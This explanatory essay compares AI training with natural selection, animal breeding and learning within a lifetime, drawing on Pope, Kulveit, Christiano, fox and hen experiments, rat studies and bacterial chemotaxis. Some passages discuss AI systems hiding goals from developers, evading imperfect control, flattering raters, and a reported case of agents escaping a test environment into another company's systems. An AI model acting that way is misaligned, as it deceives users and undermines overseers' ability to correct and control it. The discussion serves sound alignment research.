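Pope mainly disputes Soares's "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities could take off as suddenly as human technology, which took off within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes the human takeoff to how quickly brains learn. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain therefore makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one.

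In most species, he says, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives, culture gets about 120,000 updates for every genetic one, and he concludes that it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, and nobody has a common unit for checking this. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster.

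On this account, human abilities jumped because culture started to save a vast amount of learning that had been going to waste. AI developers waste nothing on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of small runs whose results they delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little. Pope also cites a method of training networks to be fast learners that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that loop and got about the same performance.

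He still thinks AI could improve very quickly. In 2023 he wrote that AI systems might speed up AI research, or might seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition and easier to study in advance. This is open to doubt, because AI systems that improve their successors' training are doing something quite like teaching children, and thousands of copies working faster than humans could do decades of research in much less time. Whether that counts as a sharp left turn depends partly on how short the period has to be.

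None of this settles what an AI would want. A species could learn quickly and build up a culture while still caring above all about having descendants, or it could pursue proxies for a million years without making any technological progress. Rapid progress matters because it creates new situations faster than the outer loop can respond, as happened with contraception. Developers can retrain a model far sooner than natural selection can change a species, if they notice the problem and still control the model. Pope's estimate is therefore relevant to how much time there would be to correct an AI's goals, but not to whether they would need correcting.

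### Where selection and gradient descent coincide

Natural selection and gradient descent can be mathematically close, though critics of the comparison sometimes suggest that they are different kinds of search. Natural selection keeps some of the variants that arise at random, while gradient descent computes a direction and follows it, which is part of what people mean by calling it "white-box" optimisation.

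Biologists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use as the starting point for a learning algorithm:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, f_i is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average, and it grows in proportion to how common the type already is. For the gene variant that rose from 10 to about 10.9 per cent in the earlier example, the equation gives the same rise, 0.1 × (1.1 − 1.01) = 0.009.

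Now take a system that chooses among a fixed list of options. It has one adjustable number θ_i for each option and picks option i with probability p_i = e^θ_i / Σ e^θ_j, a formula called softmax. Training raises the average reward r̄. Ordinary gradient steps change the numbers according to

dθ_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the numbers behind them. As Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the probabilities then follow

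dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. The same relationship holds when the updates happen in separate steps. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each natural-gradient update multiplies an option's probability by a factor that grows with its expected reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A gene variant's share changes the same way from one generation to the next. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised form of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, also takes the form of replicator dynamics when its steps become continuous.

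Ordinary gradient steps include an extra factor p_i, so the number behind an option that the system picks 1 per cent of the time changes a hundred times more slowly than under the natural gradient. Hennes and colleagues show the effect with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails for the rest. By the time tails becomes the better choice, a learner using ordinary steps has almost stopped choosing it and is slow to switch back.

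The two processes also differ when options are tied. Suppose two options earn the same top reward, and one starts out twice as likely as the other. Under the replicator equation, it remains twice as likely however long training lasts. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient steps its lead keeps growing, provided that some other option does worse. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two options in either case, so their starting probabilities determine the result. If the options are whole patterns of behaviour that differ only outside training, the choice between them depends on where training happened to start.

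Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether training can select between two patterns of behaviour. They first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two styles. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical, and the model initially used each style about half the time. They then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, and the model came to behave as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. Refusing B questions earned no reward at this stage, but it was part of the pattern that did, much as a gene variant can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Because both patterns were deliberately built into the model beforehand, the experiment shows what selection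 among existing behaviours can do, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

A different result concerns the weights themselves. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple evolutionary procedure:

1. Add a small random number to every weight of a network.
2. If the loss stays the same or falls, keep the change.
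3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

The random numbers have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful changes. No step computes a slope. Yet for very small mutations, each weight x_i follows

dx_i/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂x_i + random noise

Without the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Harmful mutations are less likely to survive, so the surviving ones together move the network downhill. Averaging over many separate runs also cancels out the noise. Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 7,489 weights and biases learning a wave-shaped curve. The average of 100 evolved networks was nearly identical to the network that gradient descent produced.

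The result holds only if the mutations are small, the loss is a fixed function of the weights, and the procedure changes one network at a time. It does not cover methods in which networks exchange parts or change their structure. Real evolution satisfies these conditions only roughly, if at all, because natural populations mix genes through sex, some mutations have large effects, and the fitness of a trait depends on what other organisms are doing.

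Even a perfect match would not answer Pope's objection, which is about what the search acts on. The theorem compares two ways of changing a network's weights. Natural selection changed genomes rather than the connections in anyone's brain, and those genomes then set up brains that did their own learning. The theorem is a good reply, though, to the claim that random mutation and computed gradients could never lead to similar results.

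### A model with two weights

This objection would not apply to a cause of the human outcome that does not depend on genomes. The obvious candidate is that different inner workings can produce the same behaviour in training. A very small model is enough to see how this affects both natural selection and gradient descent.

Suppose a model rates food. Its first input is 1 if the food is nourishing and 0 if not, and its second input is 1 if the food is sweet and 0 if not. The rating is w1 times the first input plus w2 times the second. Every food in training is both nourishing and sweet, and the right rating is always 1. The loss is therefore

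L = (w1 + w2 − 1)² / 2

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 has a loss of zero. On a graph of w1 against w2, these pairs form a straight line.

The slope of the loss with respect to either weight is w1 + w2 − 1, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount and w1 − w2 stays fixed. From (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1) and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. Training ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.9, −0.3), the sum of the weights has to rise by 0.4, so each weight gains 0.2 and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). The two trained models have the same loss, and they differ only because their initial weights differed.

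Mutation and selection also bring the weights to the line, but the weights then take a random walk along it. From (0.5, 0.5), a mutation that adds 0.03 to one weight and subtracts 0.03 from the other doesn't change the loss, so selection doesn't remove it. In the procedure that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, with mutations of typical size 0.01, this random walk would change w1 − w2 by about 1.4 over 10,000 mutations. Two lineages that start at (0.5, 0.5) might reach (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2).

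All these models rate the training foods correctly. They disagree about foods that have only one of the two properties:

| Final weights | Nourishing and sweet | Nourishing only | Sweet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.1, −0.1), gradient descent from (0.9, −0.3) | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| (−0.2, 1.2), one possible evolved lineage | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

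The last model would rate sucralose higher than any food in its training and would mark down a nourishing food that was not sweet. The model that started at (0.9, −0.3) would do nearly the opposite.

In the example, the lineages drift in both directions, so their average stays close to (0.5, 0.5), where gradient descent ends up from (0, 0). But an individual lineage may be far from that average, and the theorem about averages doesn't rule this out. This matters to anyone who has to rely on one evolved system or who belongs to one evolved species, because that system or species comes from an individual lineage.

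Gradient descent is more predictable here, because the initial weights determine where it ends. Training on small random batches of foods would not change this, since every food in training pushes the two weights equally. Developers can add a small penalty for large weights, which slowly evens the two out and leads to roughly (0.5, 0.5) from any start. Natural selection might have a similar bias if a sense that did nothing useful took energy to maintain. Such biases favour some solutions over others, but not necessarily the one the developers had in mind.

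Developers can remove the ambiguity by adding one training case, a food that is nourishing but not sweet, with a rating of 1. Then only (1, 0) has zero loss, and both gradient descent and mutation with strict selection will approach it. This is the optimist's argument about supervision in *The Standard Analogy*. Developers can add whatever cases they like, whereas our ancestors met only the foods that happened to exist. But someone has to think of the relevant case, which is easy with two inputs but may not be with a language model.

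A model this small has no goals, and real networks might rarely settle on solutions as lopsided as the one in the table's last row. Still, the ambiguity affects both natural selection and gradient descent, with or without an inner loop. It follows from simple algebra, so establishing it doesn't require evidence from human evolution.

### Does a known mechanism cancel the analogy?

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden rise, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI development. He compares evolution to a car company whose vehicles sometimes explode. An investigation finds that the company uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective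 left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and let it run without supervision.

The form of the argument is sound. Scientists reasoned the same way about saccharin, but they had identified the mechanism, shown that it accounted for the rats' tumours, and checked that it was missing in people. Pope's argument works only if all of this holds for evolution too. Some of his conditions also seem stricter than necessary. An inner learner would be dangerous whether or not anyone built it deliberately, and it would not need billions of times the resources of the outer loop if it were better at the tasks that mattered.

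Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the claim that we know the mechanism. Animals had many ways of passing things on without genes long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thinks this suggests a high-capacity channel for learning by imitation. He asks why, if so much knowledge was being lost and animals already had the means to save it, they had not done so. The neurons are weaker evidence than he implies, since monkeys do not imitate much. A commenter replied that none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language.

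The reply about language may help Kulveit, because language could have appeared suddenly. He imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors could have had more than enough capacity to pass on the string without having the string itself. Their abilities would have jumped when somebody stumbled on it, and nobody could have predicted the jump by measuring learning speed. Kulveit suggests that culture may have worked a little like this. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, a second evolutionary search began among the ideas themselves, and it found fire, language and trade much faster than genetic evolution could have.

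The archaeological record is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. One commenter under Kulveit's post notes that Neanderthal stone tools stayed much the same for around half a million years, while the technology of *Homo sapiens* kept improving. Another replies that early *Homo sapiens* had no great advantage over other humans, and that the real change came about 12,000 years ago with farming, which began independently in several places. A reader of Pope's essay argues that if culture explains why modern humans pulled ahead of their relatives, something else has to explain why farming societies later pulled ahead of other humans, who also had culture. Pope's explanation may well be partly right, but it is too uncertain to rule out every other lesson.

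Uncertainty about the mechanism weakens the human evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Some invented numbers illustrate this for the claim about goals. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that evolution's two loops fully account for the human outcome. If they do, people had a 90 per cent chance of ending up indifferent to genetic fitness, whatever is true of gradient descent. The other 20 per cent is the chance that the cause is something all such searches share. In that case, the chance of indifference was 90 per cent if such searches usually leave a gap between goal and objective, and 30 per cent if they rarely do. Overall, the human outcome had a probability of 0.90 if gaps are usual and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if they are rare. Someone who began at even odds should now think it about 54 per cent likely that gaps are usual.

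If people had planned their lives around their genetic fitness, and kept doing so after inventing contraception, many would have taken this as a sign that training instils its objective. It would therefore be odd to say that the actual outcome is no evidence at all. But a shift from 50 to 54 per cent is small, and there would be no shift if the two-loop explanation were certain. Pope overstates his conclusion, and so does anyone who treats the human case as strong evidence about what usually happens.

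Kulveit also thinks the comparison between genes and brains is reasonable up to a point, but notes that evolution kept the brains of every other species mostly in line with fitness. If culture caused the human exception, the relevant question about AI is whether anything similar could develop among AI systems. He doubts anyone knows how to apply the human case to AI. In particular, he thinks the relation between a human brain and its culture is very different from the relation between a training process and the network it produces.

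There is also a more practical reason to rely less on evolution, which does not depend on explaining the human case. Researchers can now train a model, change its circumstances and watch what it does, which no one can do with human evolution. The Alice and Bob experiment needed only a small model and five repetitions, and Barzdukas and colleagues could reverse the rewards to check that the result reversed as well. Evolution was a reasonable place to look for evidence in 2005, when nobody could train a network that held a conversation. Direct evidence makes it less useful, much as a doctor who has measured a patient's blood pressure, even with a mediocre device, has little use for the average of the patient's age group.

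Direct evidence also has limits, because experiments on current models may be a poor guide to much more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about AIs that can reshape their surroundings as humans have, and no experiment on a weaker model fully reproduces that situation. Humans are the only known example of it, but a single example is limited evidence, its cause is disputed, and human brains came about through a genome. The human case therefore can't supply much of the evidence that the experiments leave out.

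## Do breeding or learning within a lifetime make better comparisons?

Animal breeding and human learning might each resemble AI training more closely than human evolution does. Breeders choose the trait they want and can change course if they dislike the result. People acquire their adult wants by learning, which adjusts connections between neurons somewhat as gradient descent adjusts weights. Those who start from these cases usually end up more hopeful about AI than those who start from the example of contraception.

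### Choosing the trait

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the breeding comparison in 2022, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (readiness to accept correction) would quite likely produce people who were friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. He adds that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's. His prediction is tentative and untested, and it depends on the breeders' abilities keeping up with those of the people they breed.

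A later reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same case with dogs. The people who turned wolves into dogs controlled the animals' surroundings and favoured good behaviour, much as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Breeders weren't trying to maximise dogs' genetic fitness, so it would be odd to judge dogs by that standard. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But the reply concedes that a well-behaved dog need not want what people want, so superintelligent dogs might replace their owners with more devoted and playful ones.

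### Foxes bred for tameness

Dogs became tame long before anyone kept records, but one experiment repeated part of the process in foxes. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev, soon joined by Lyudmila Trut, began breeding silver foxes from fur farms at an institute in Novosibirsk. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that the breeders first excluded fearful and aggressive animals and then selected for friendliness to people. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they judged each fox by its reaction to human contact, such as an approaching gloved hand, and bred from roughly the tamest 10 per cent of each generation.

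Some foxes were markedly tamer by the sixth generation. Trut later reported that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation belonged to an "elite" class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The share rose to 35 per cent in the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s.

Measurements of stress suggest that selecting foxes for a visible reaction also reduced some of the fear behind it, rather than just producing frightened foxes that stood still during the test. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reviews a comparison of 12 to 19 foxes from a line with more than 30 generations of this selection and 9 or 10 ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The selected foxes were more willing to eat in front of a person and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, both before and after being caught and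 restrained. The groups were small, but crosses between the two lines gave intermediate results, as expected if the difference was inherited.

The speed of the change is less certain. Farmers had already kept these foxes in captivity for about 50 years, and *Fear and Foxes* points out that if the founders were partly tame, nobody can tell how fast tameness evolved. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that domestication traits like the tame foxes' floppy ears and curly tails existed in farm foxes before the experiment. They also occur in a second line, which the institute bred for aggression. Popular accounts often describe these traits as unplanned results of selecting for behaviour, but the experimenters may also have favoured foxes that looked appealing.

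That second line shows how much the result depends on what the breeder selects for. The tame line is encouraging for developers who can measure something close to the disposition they want. But foxes don't know what the test is for, and a fox that knew could have passed without being tame.

### Hens bred for eggs

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, ran an experiment in which the measured trait was less directly related to how the animals treated one another. Laying hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death. Breeders had usually selected the best individual layers. From 1982, Muir instead housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected whole families according to how their cage performed.

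In 1996 Muir reported that yearly mortality in the shared cages had fallen from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. Over the experiment, annual egg production per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, largely because more hens survived to lay. His unselected control hens lived one to a cage, so we can't tell from these figures how an unselected flock would have fared in shared cages in the same years. But when researchers later put different lines into cages of twelve, a commercial line bred for individual performance had far more deaths than Muir's hens, and pecking was a major cause.

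A simple formula shows why the unit of selection matters. Write a hen's egg output as

P_i = d_i + Σ s_j

where d_i is her own effect on her laying and s_j is the effect that each cagemate j has on it. Her effect on the others, s_i, is missing from her own record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inherited tendency to bully gains a hen 10 eggs a year and costs each of her eight cagemates 3. A breeder who ranks individuals will favour bullies. Once all nine hens are bullies, each gains 10 eggs and loses 24, so each lays 14 fewer than before. A breeder who ranks whole families will reject the bullies, because their sisters share the tendency and the cage as a whole does worse.

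Both kinds of breeder wanted eggs, and neither had to score aggression. Aggression rose or fell depending on whether it improved the score the breeder used. An AI developer who rewards each system for its own results could likewise favour systems that succeed at the expense of others, even if the developer would object on seeing this happen. Muir's success also shows that a better score can correct the problem, provided someone notices it, and hen deaths make it easier to notice.

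### What breeders fail to check

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, responded to the breeding comparison with the example of a tiger's colour. Tigers look bright orange to humans but can be well hidden from their prey, many of which cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection did not constrain how the coat looked to anyone else. The staff member expects training to constrain AI only along the dimensions that developers think to test. Breeders also start with a dog, whose basic nature they know, while AI systems can vary in many more ways.

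The same reply mentions bulldogs and pugs, which have trouble breathing. This is a weaker example, since breeders could hear the problem and kept breeding them because they liked flat faces. It shows that breeders may accept a known harm to get something they want, which is a different problem from failing to notice one.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will amount to natural selection and favour selfish ones. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions but has often produced meek and obedient animals, so the conditions don't determine which traits selection will favour.

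Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if humans decide which members breed, and feral if it escapes that control. So far, developers have decided which AI systems to build, copy and discard, so AI counts as domesticated. They warn that domestication does not make AI safe, because an army could select AI weapons for lethality, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness.

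Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, a team of two biologists and an AI researcher, made nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026) but reached a gloomier conclusion. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They do not think that keeping to breeder scenarios is enough. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, farm breeding selected for traits that left people's control intact, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people or escape. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

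This objection identifies a difference that could cancel the reassuring part of the analogy, since nobody has bred dogs for the ability to outwit their breeders. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfishness. They reply that this explanation is nearly circular, because the AI must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. Their reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but an AI that isn't selfish could have the same reason to hide almost any goal its developers would train away, such as the success of some cause.

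The exchange continued in July. Müller and colleagues argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures harder to find. Boudry agreed in *What Does AI Want?* that there was some risk, but answered that breeders had always worked this way, selecting animals for thousands of years by what they could see, with no knowledge of genetics.

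He is right about breeders, but their rare failures were usually small. Suppose an AI does something disastrous in one in 10,000 situations. A test of 1,000 random situations would miss this about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If people then used the system a million times, they should expect about 100 such failures. A breeder can stop breeding from a vicious dog after its first bite, but that remedy is less useful if the first failure is catastrophic.

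A developer can also control which AI systems are reproduced without controlling how they behave. A comment under Boudry's essay gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI still decided which models to train and keep, so the agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense even while they were doing something nobody had authorised. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the line between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds for when a system has crossed it.

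### One brain, one lifetime

Pope thinks the best human comparison is with learning within a lifetime, leaving out genetic fitness. In this comparison, the brain's innate reward signals, such as pleasure at a sweet taste, correspond to the training objective, and an adult's values correspond to whatever the trained system pursues. Human learning and neural network training both repeatedly adjust the connections that produce behaviour within a single learner. There are also billions of people to study, whereas human evolution happened once.

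If training is compared to learning within a lifetime, contraception is no longer a failure of training, since the brain rewards sex rather than genetic fitness. The lesson for developers is mostly to be careful about what they reward. They can also change the reward, whereas parents cannot stop a child's brain from sometimes making cruelty or cheating enjoyable.

Reward signals are a poor guide to an individual adult's values. Siblings with similar innate circuits may grow up to want very different things. Most people who believe that heroin would give them intense pleasure still do not want to take it, so people do not simply pursue whatever would produce the most reward. If AIs are similar, that is reassuring about the risk of an AI seizing control of its own reward, but it makes the AI's goals harder to predict from the reward alone. The comparison is imperfect, since a baby's brain starts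 with a lot of evolved structure, including social instincts, while a network usually starts from random weights.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes keeps evolution in the comparison but likens it to the human programmers who would design an AI. He divides the brain into a large learning part, which includes the cortex, and a smaller "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies the steering part, which sends the learning part rewards and other signals. In his comparison, the programmers would design the AI's steering part. They would also write a learning algorithm, which corresponds to the brain's learning part. He compares what the AI comes to want to an adult's desires.

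Under this mapping, human evolution is like a designer who tries to control what a learner wants and partly succeeds. But Byrnes is describing a future AI built around a brain-like algorithm that he thinks nobody has invented yet, and he does not expect it to look much like a deep network trained by gradient descent. His mapping is therefore less informative about current language models, although developers do design the reward signals for those models. Programmers may also have far fewer chances to test their designs than evolution had, with countless animals over hundreds of millions of years.

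### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

How much control a designer could have depends on whether innate circuits can produce the right desire in a situation the learner has never faced. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan that tested this in rats. The rats had never been short of salt. Each time a metal lever appeared in the cage, a dose of water as salty as the Dead Sea then went into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink from the lever.

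The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them sodium-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt while deficient. Nibbling had no effect, since the lever only signalled that salt water was coming.

A simple learner that stores one value for the lever would not have done this. Suppose it updates the value V after each reward r by the rule

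V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If salt water has always had a reward of −1, V settles at −1. Salt deprivation changes the reward to +1, but V remains −1 until the learner tastes salt again. V rises to −0.8 after one taste and becomes positive only after seven, whereas the rats needed no further tastes.

Most likely, the rats had learned what taste the lever predicted, and innate circuits set the value of that taste according to what the body needed at the time. Other experiments support this. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes salt-deprived rats that sought out a sour or bitter flavour they had previously tasted with salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, salt-deprived rats preferred a compartment where they had once drunk salt solution, while normal rats preferred one where they had drunk water. The preferences reversed when the researchers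 switched which rats were deprived.

An AI could behave similarly if its planner applied a reward rule to imagined outcomes and that rule took the AI's current needs into account. PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, learns to estimate rewards from those it has received, so it would have no basis for valuing salt in a state it had never experienced.

Not every want is under innate control. Byrnes now describes his first post as deprecated. Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), discusses rats that could press a lever for sugar-water or pull a chain for food pellets. When thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had previously received sugar-water while thirsty, so they had to learn from experience that it was especially satisfying in that state. The two experiments differ in the bodily need and in whether the rats' actions had ever produced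 the reward, so they do not by themselves show where innate control ends.

The salt result is also less surprising given the rats' ancestry. These rats had never lacked salt, but many of their ancestors had, and those that sought it were more likely to survive. In Byrnes's mapping, evolution corresponds to the designer, so the response was built in for a situation that had occurred before. The experiment gives no reason to expect a suitable want in a situation new to both the learner and its designer, as contraception was for humans. A want for salt is also easy to specify because the tongue detects salt directly, whereas developers have no comparable sensor for honesty.

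### Different comparisons, different predictions

Suppose developers train a customer-service assistant by rewarding it when customers rate its answers highly. What people expect it to pursue will depend on the comparison they choose:

| Comparison | What the ratings correspond to | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Genetic fitness | The assistant wants things that used to accompany high ratings, and finds new ways to get them as its abilities grow |
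| Selective breeding | The breeder's measured trait | It earns high ratings, sometimes in ways the developers would dislike, and they can change the test if they notice |
| Learning within a lifetime | Innate reward signals | It comes to want whatever earned it high ratings, which could be solving problems or flattering customers |
| Byrnes's mapping | Signals from a steering system | Its wants depend on how well the developers designed those signals, including for situations it has not yet met |

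The comparisons also suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks like a breeder would look for harms that the ratings miss and score those too, as Muir did by judging whole cages. Someone who thinks about childhood would focus on what the assistant is trained on early, before flattery becomes a habit. Someone persuaded by the comparison with human evolution might doubt that either remedy would keep working once the assistant became much more capable.

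Breeding is like training in that people choose the criterion, while learning within a lifetime is like training in how the learner changes. We can't tell from either similarity whether this assistant will end up solving problems or flattering customers, because both strategies could get high ratings. The developers would learn more by testing it on cases where the honest answer displeases the customer.

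## What does a bacterium swimming toward sugar show about reading goals from a mechanism?

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims toward certain sugars and amino acids. Biologists know nearly every protein involved in this chemotaxis (movement toward or away from a chemical), so they can come close to tracing the behaviour to the exact parts that produce it. Nobody can trace a person's wish for children, or a tame fox's fondness for people, to exact parts of the brain. The bacterium is therefore a good test of whether knowing how a system works is enough to tell what its goal is.

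### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating a few long filaments, called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, so its next run starts in a new, largely random direction. According to *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, a run normally lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reprints the path of a cell that researchers tracked in 1972. It made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second.

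The cell cannot point itself at sugar. Most bacteria are also too small to compare the concentrations at their two ends, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains, so the cell compares the current concentration with the one a moment ago. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising.

This is enough to get it to the sugar. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and after each tumble it is equally likely to head up or down the gradient. Its runs last 1.3 seconds on the way up and 1.0 seconds on the way down, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction takes it 26 micrometres up and 20 back, a gain of 6 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. It therefore climbs at 2.4 micrometres a second, even though half its runs go the wrong way, and would cover a millimetre in about seven minutes. Real cells swim in three dimensions, and most runs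 are at an angle to the gradient. If run length varied smoothly with the angle, the drift would be about a third as fast.

### From receptor to motor

Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, sets out the chain of events that connects a molecule outside the cell to a motor:

1. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor for chemotaxis, which are proteins that span the cell's inner membrane. One binds the amino acid serine and another binds aspartate. A third responds to galactose and ribose, after a separate protein has bound the sugar.
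2. On the inside, the receptors control CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). CheA attaches phosphate to itself and passes it to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY that carries phosphate drifts across the cell and binds to a motor, which makes the motor more likely to turn clockwise and the cell more likely to tumble. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate.
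4. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell tumbles less often and its runs get longer.

With only these parts, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could not tell one part of the broth from another. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens, to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. If an attractant stays on the receptors, methyl groups build up until CheA is as active as it was before the attractant arrived. When the attractant disappears, CheA becomes too active, and CheB removes methyl groups until the activity falls again. CheA passes phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, and the phosphate speeds up CheB's work.

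The binding of attractant changes CheA's activity almost at once, but the methyl groups take longer to catch up. Hazelbauer gives the difference as about four seconds. For that long, the methyl groups reflect the recent past while the binding reflects the present, so the cell has a short memory. A simplified model needs only one equation:

dm/dt = (c − m) / 4

Here c is the current attractant concentration, on a suitable scale, m is the memory stored in the methyl groups, and time is in seconds. The cell tumbles less often when c is greater than m. If the concentration jumps and then stays constant, the difference between c and m falls to 37 per cent of its initial size after four seconds and to less than 1 per cent after twenty. If c rises by s every second, the difference settles at four times s. The cell therefore responds to how fast the attractant concentration is increasing, regardless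 of how much is present.

### Adler's tests

Biologists knew almost none of this in the 1960s. A widely accepted theory held that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical, and so in effect swim toward whatever feeds them. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this theory in a 1969 paper, much of which Lecuit reprints. Adler put a thin glass tube of a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli* for an hour. He then washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day to estimate how many cells had swum in.

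Several good foods attracted few or no cells. *E. coli* can live on glycerol alone, for example, but does not swim toward it, as the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer had found in 1888. The strongest evidence came from serine, which strongly attracted the cells. One of the main things they do with serine is turn it into pyruvate, which they use for energy. If they were sensing the energy, pyruvate should have attracted them too. They consumed it readily but were not attracted to it. To check that pyruvate was not disabling the cells, Adler mixed it with an attractant, and they responded to the attractant as usual.

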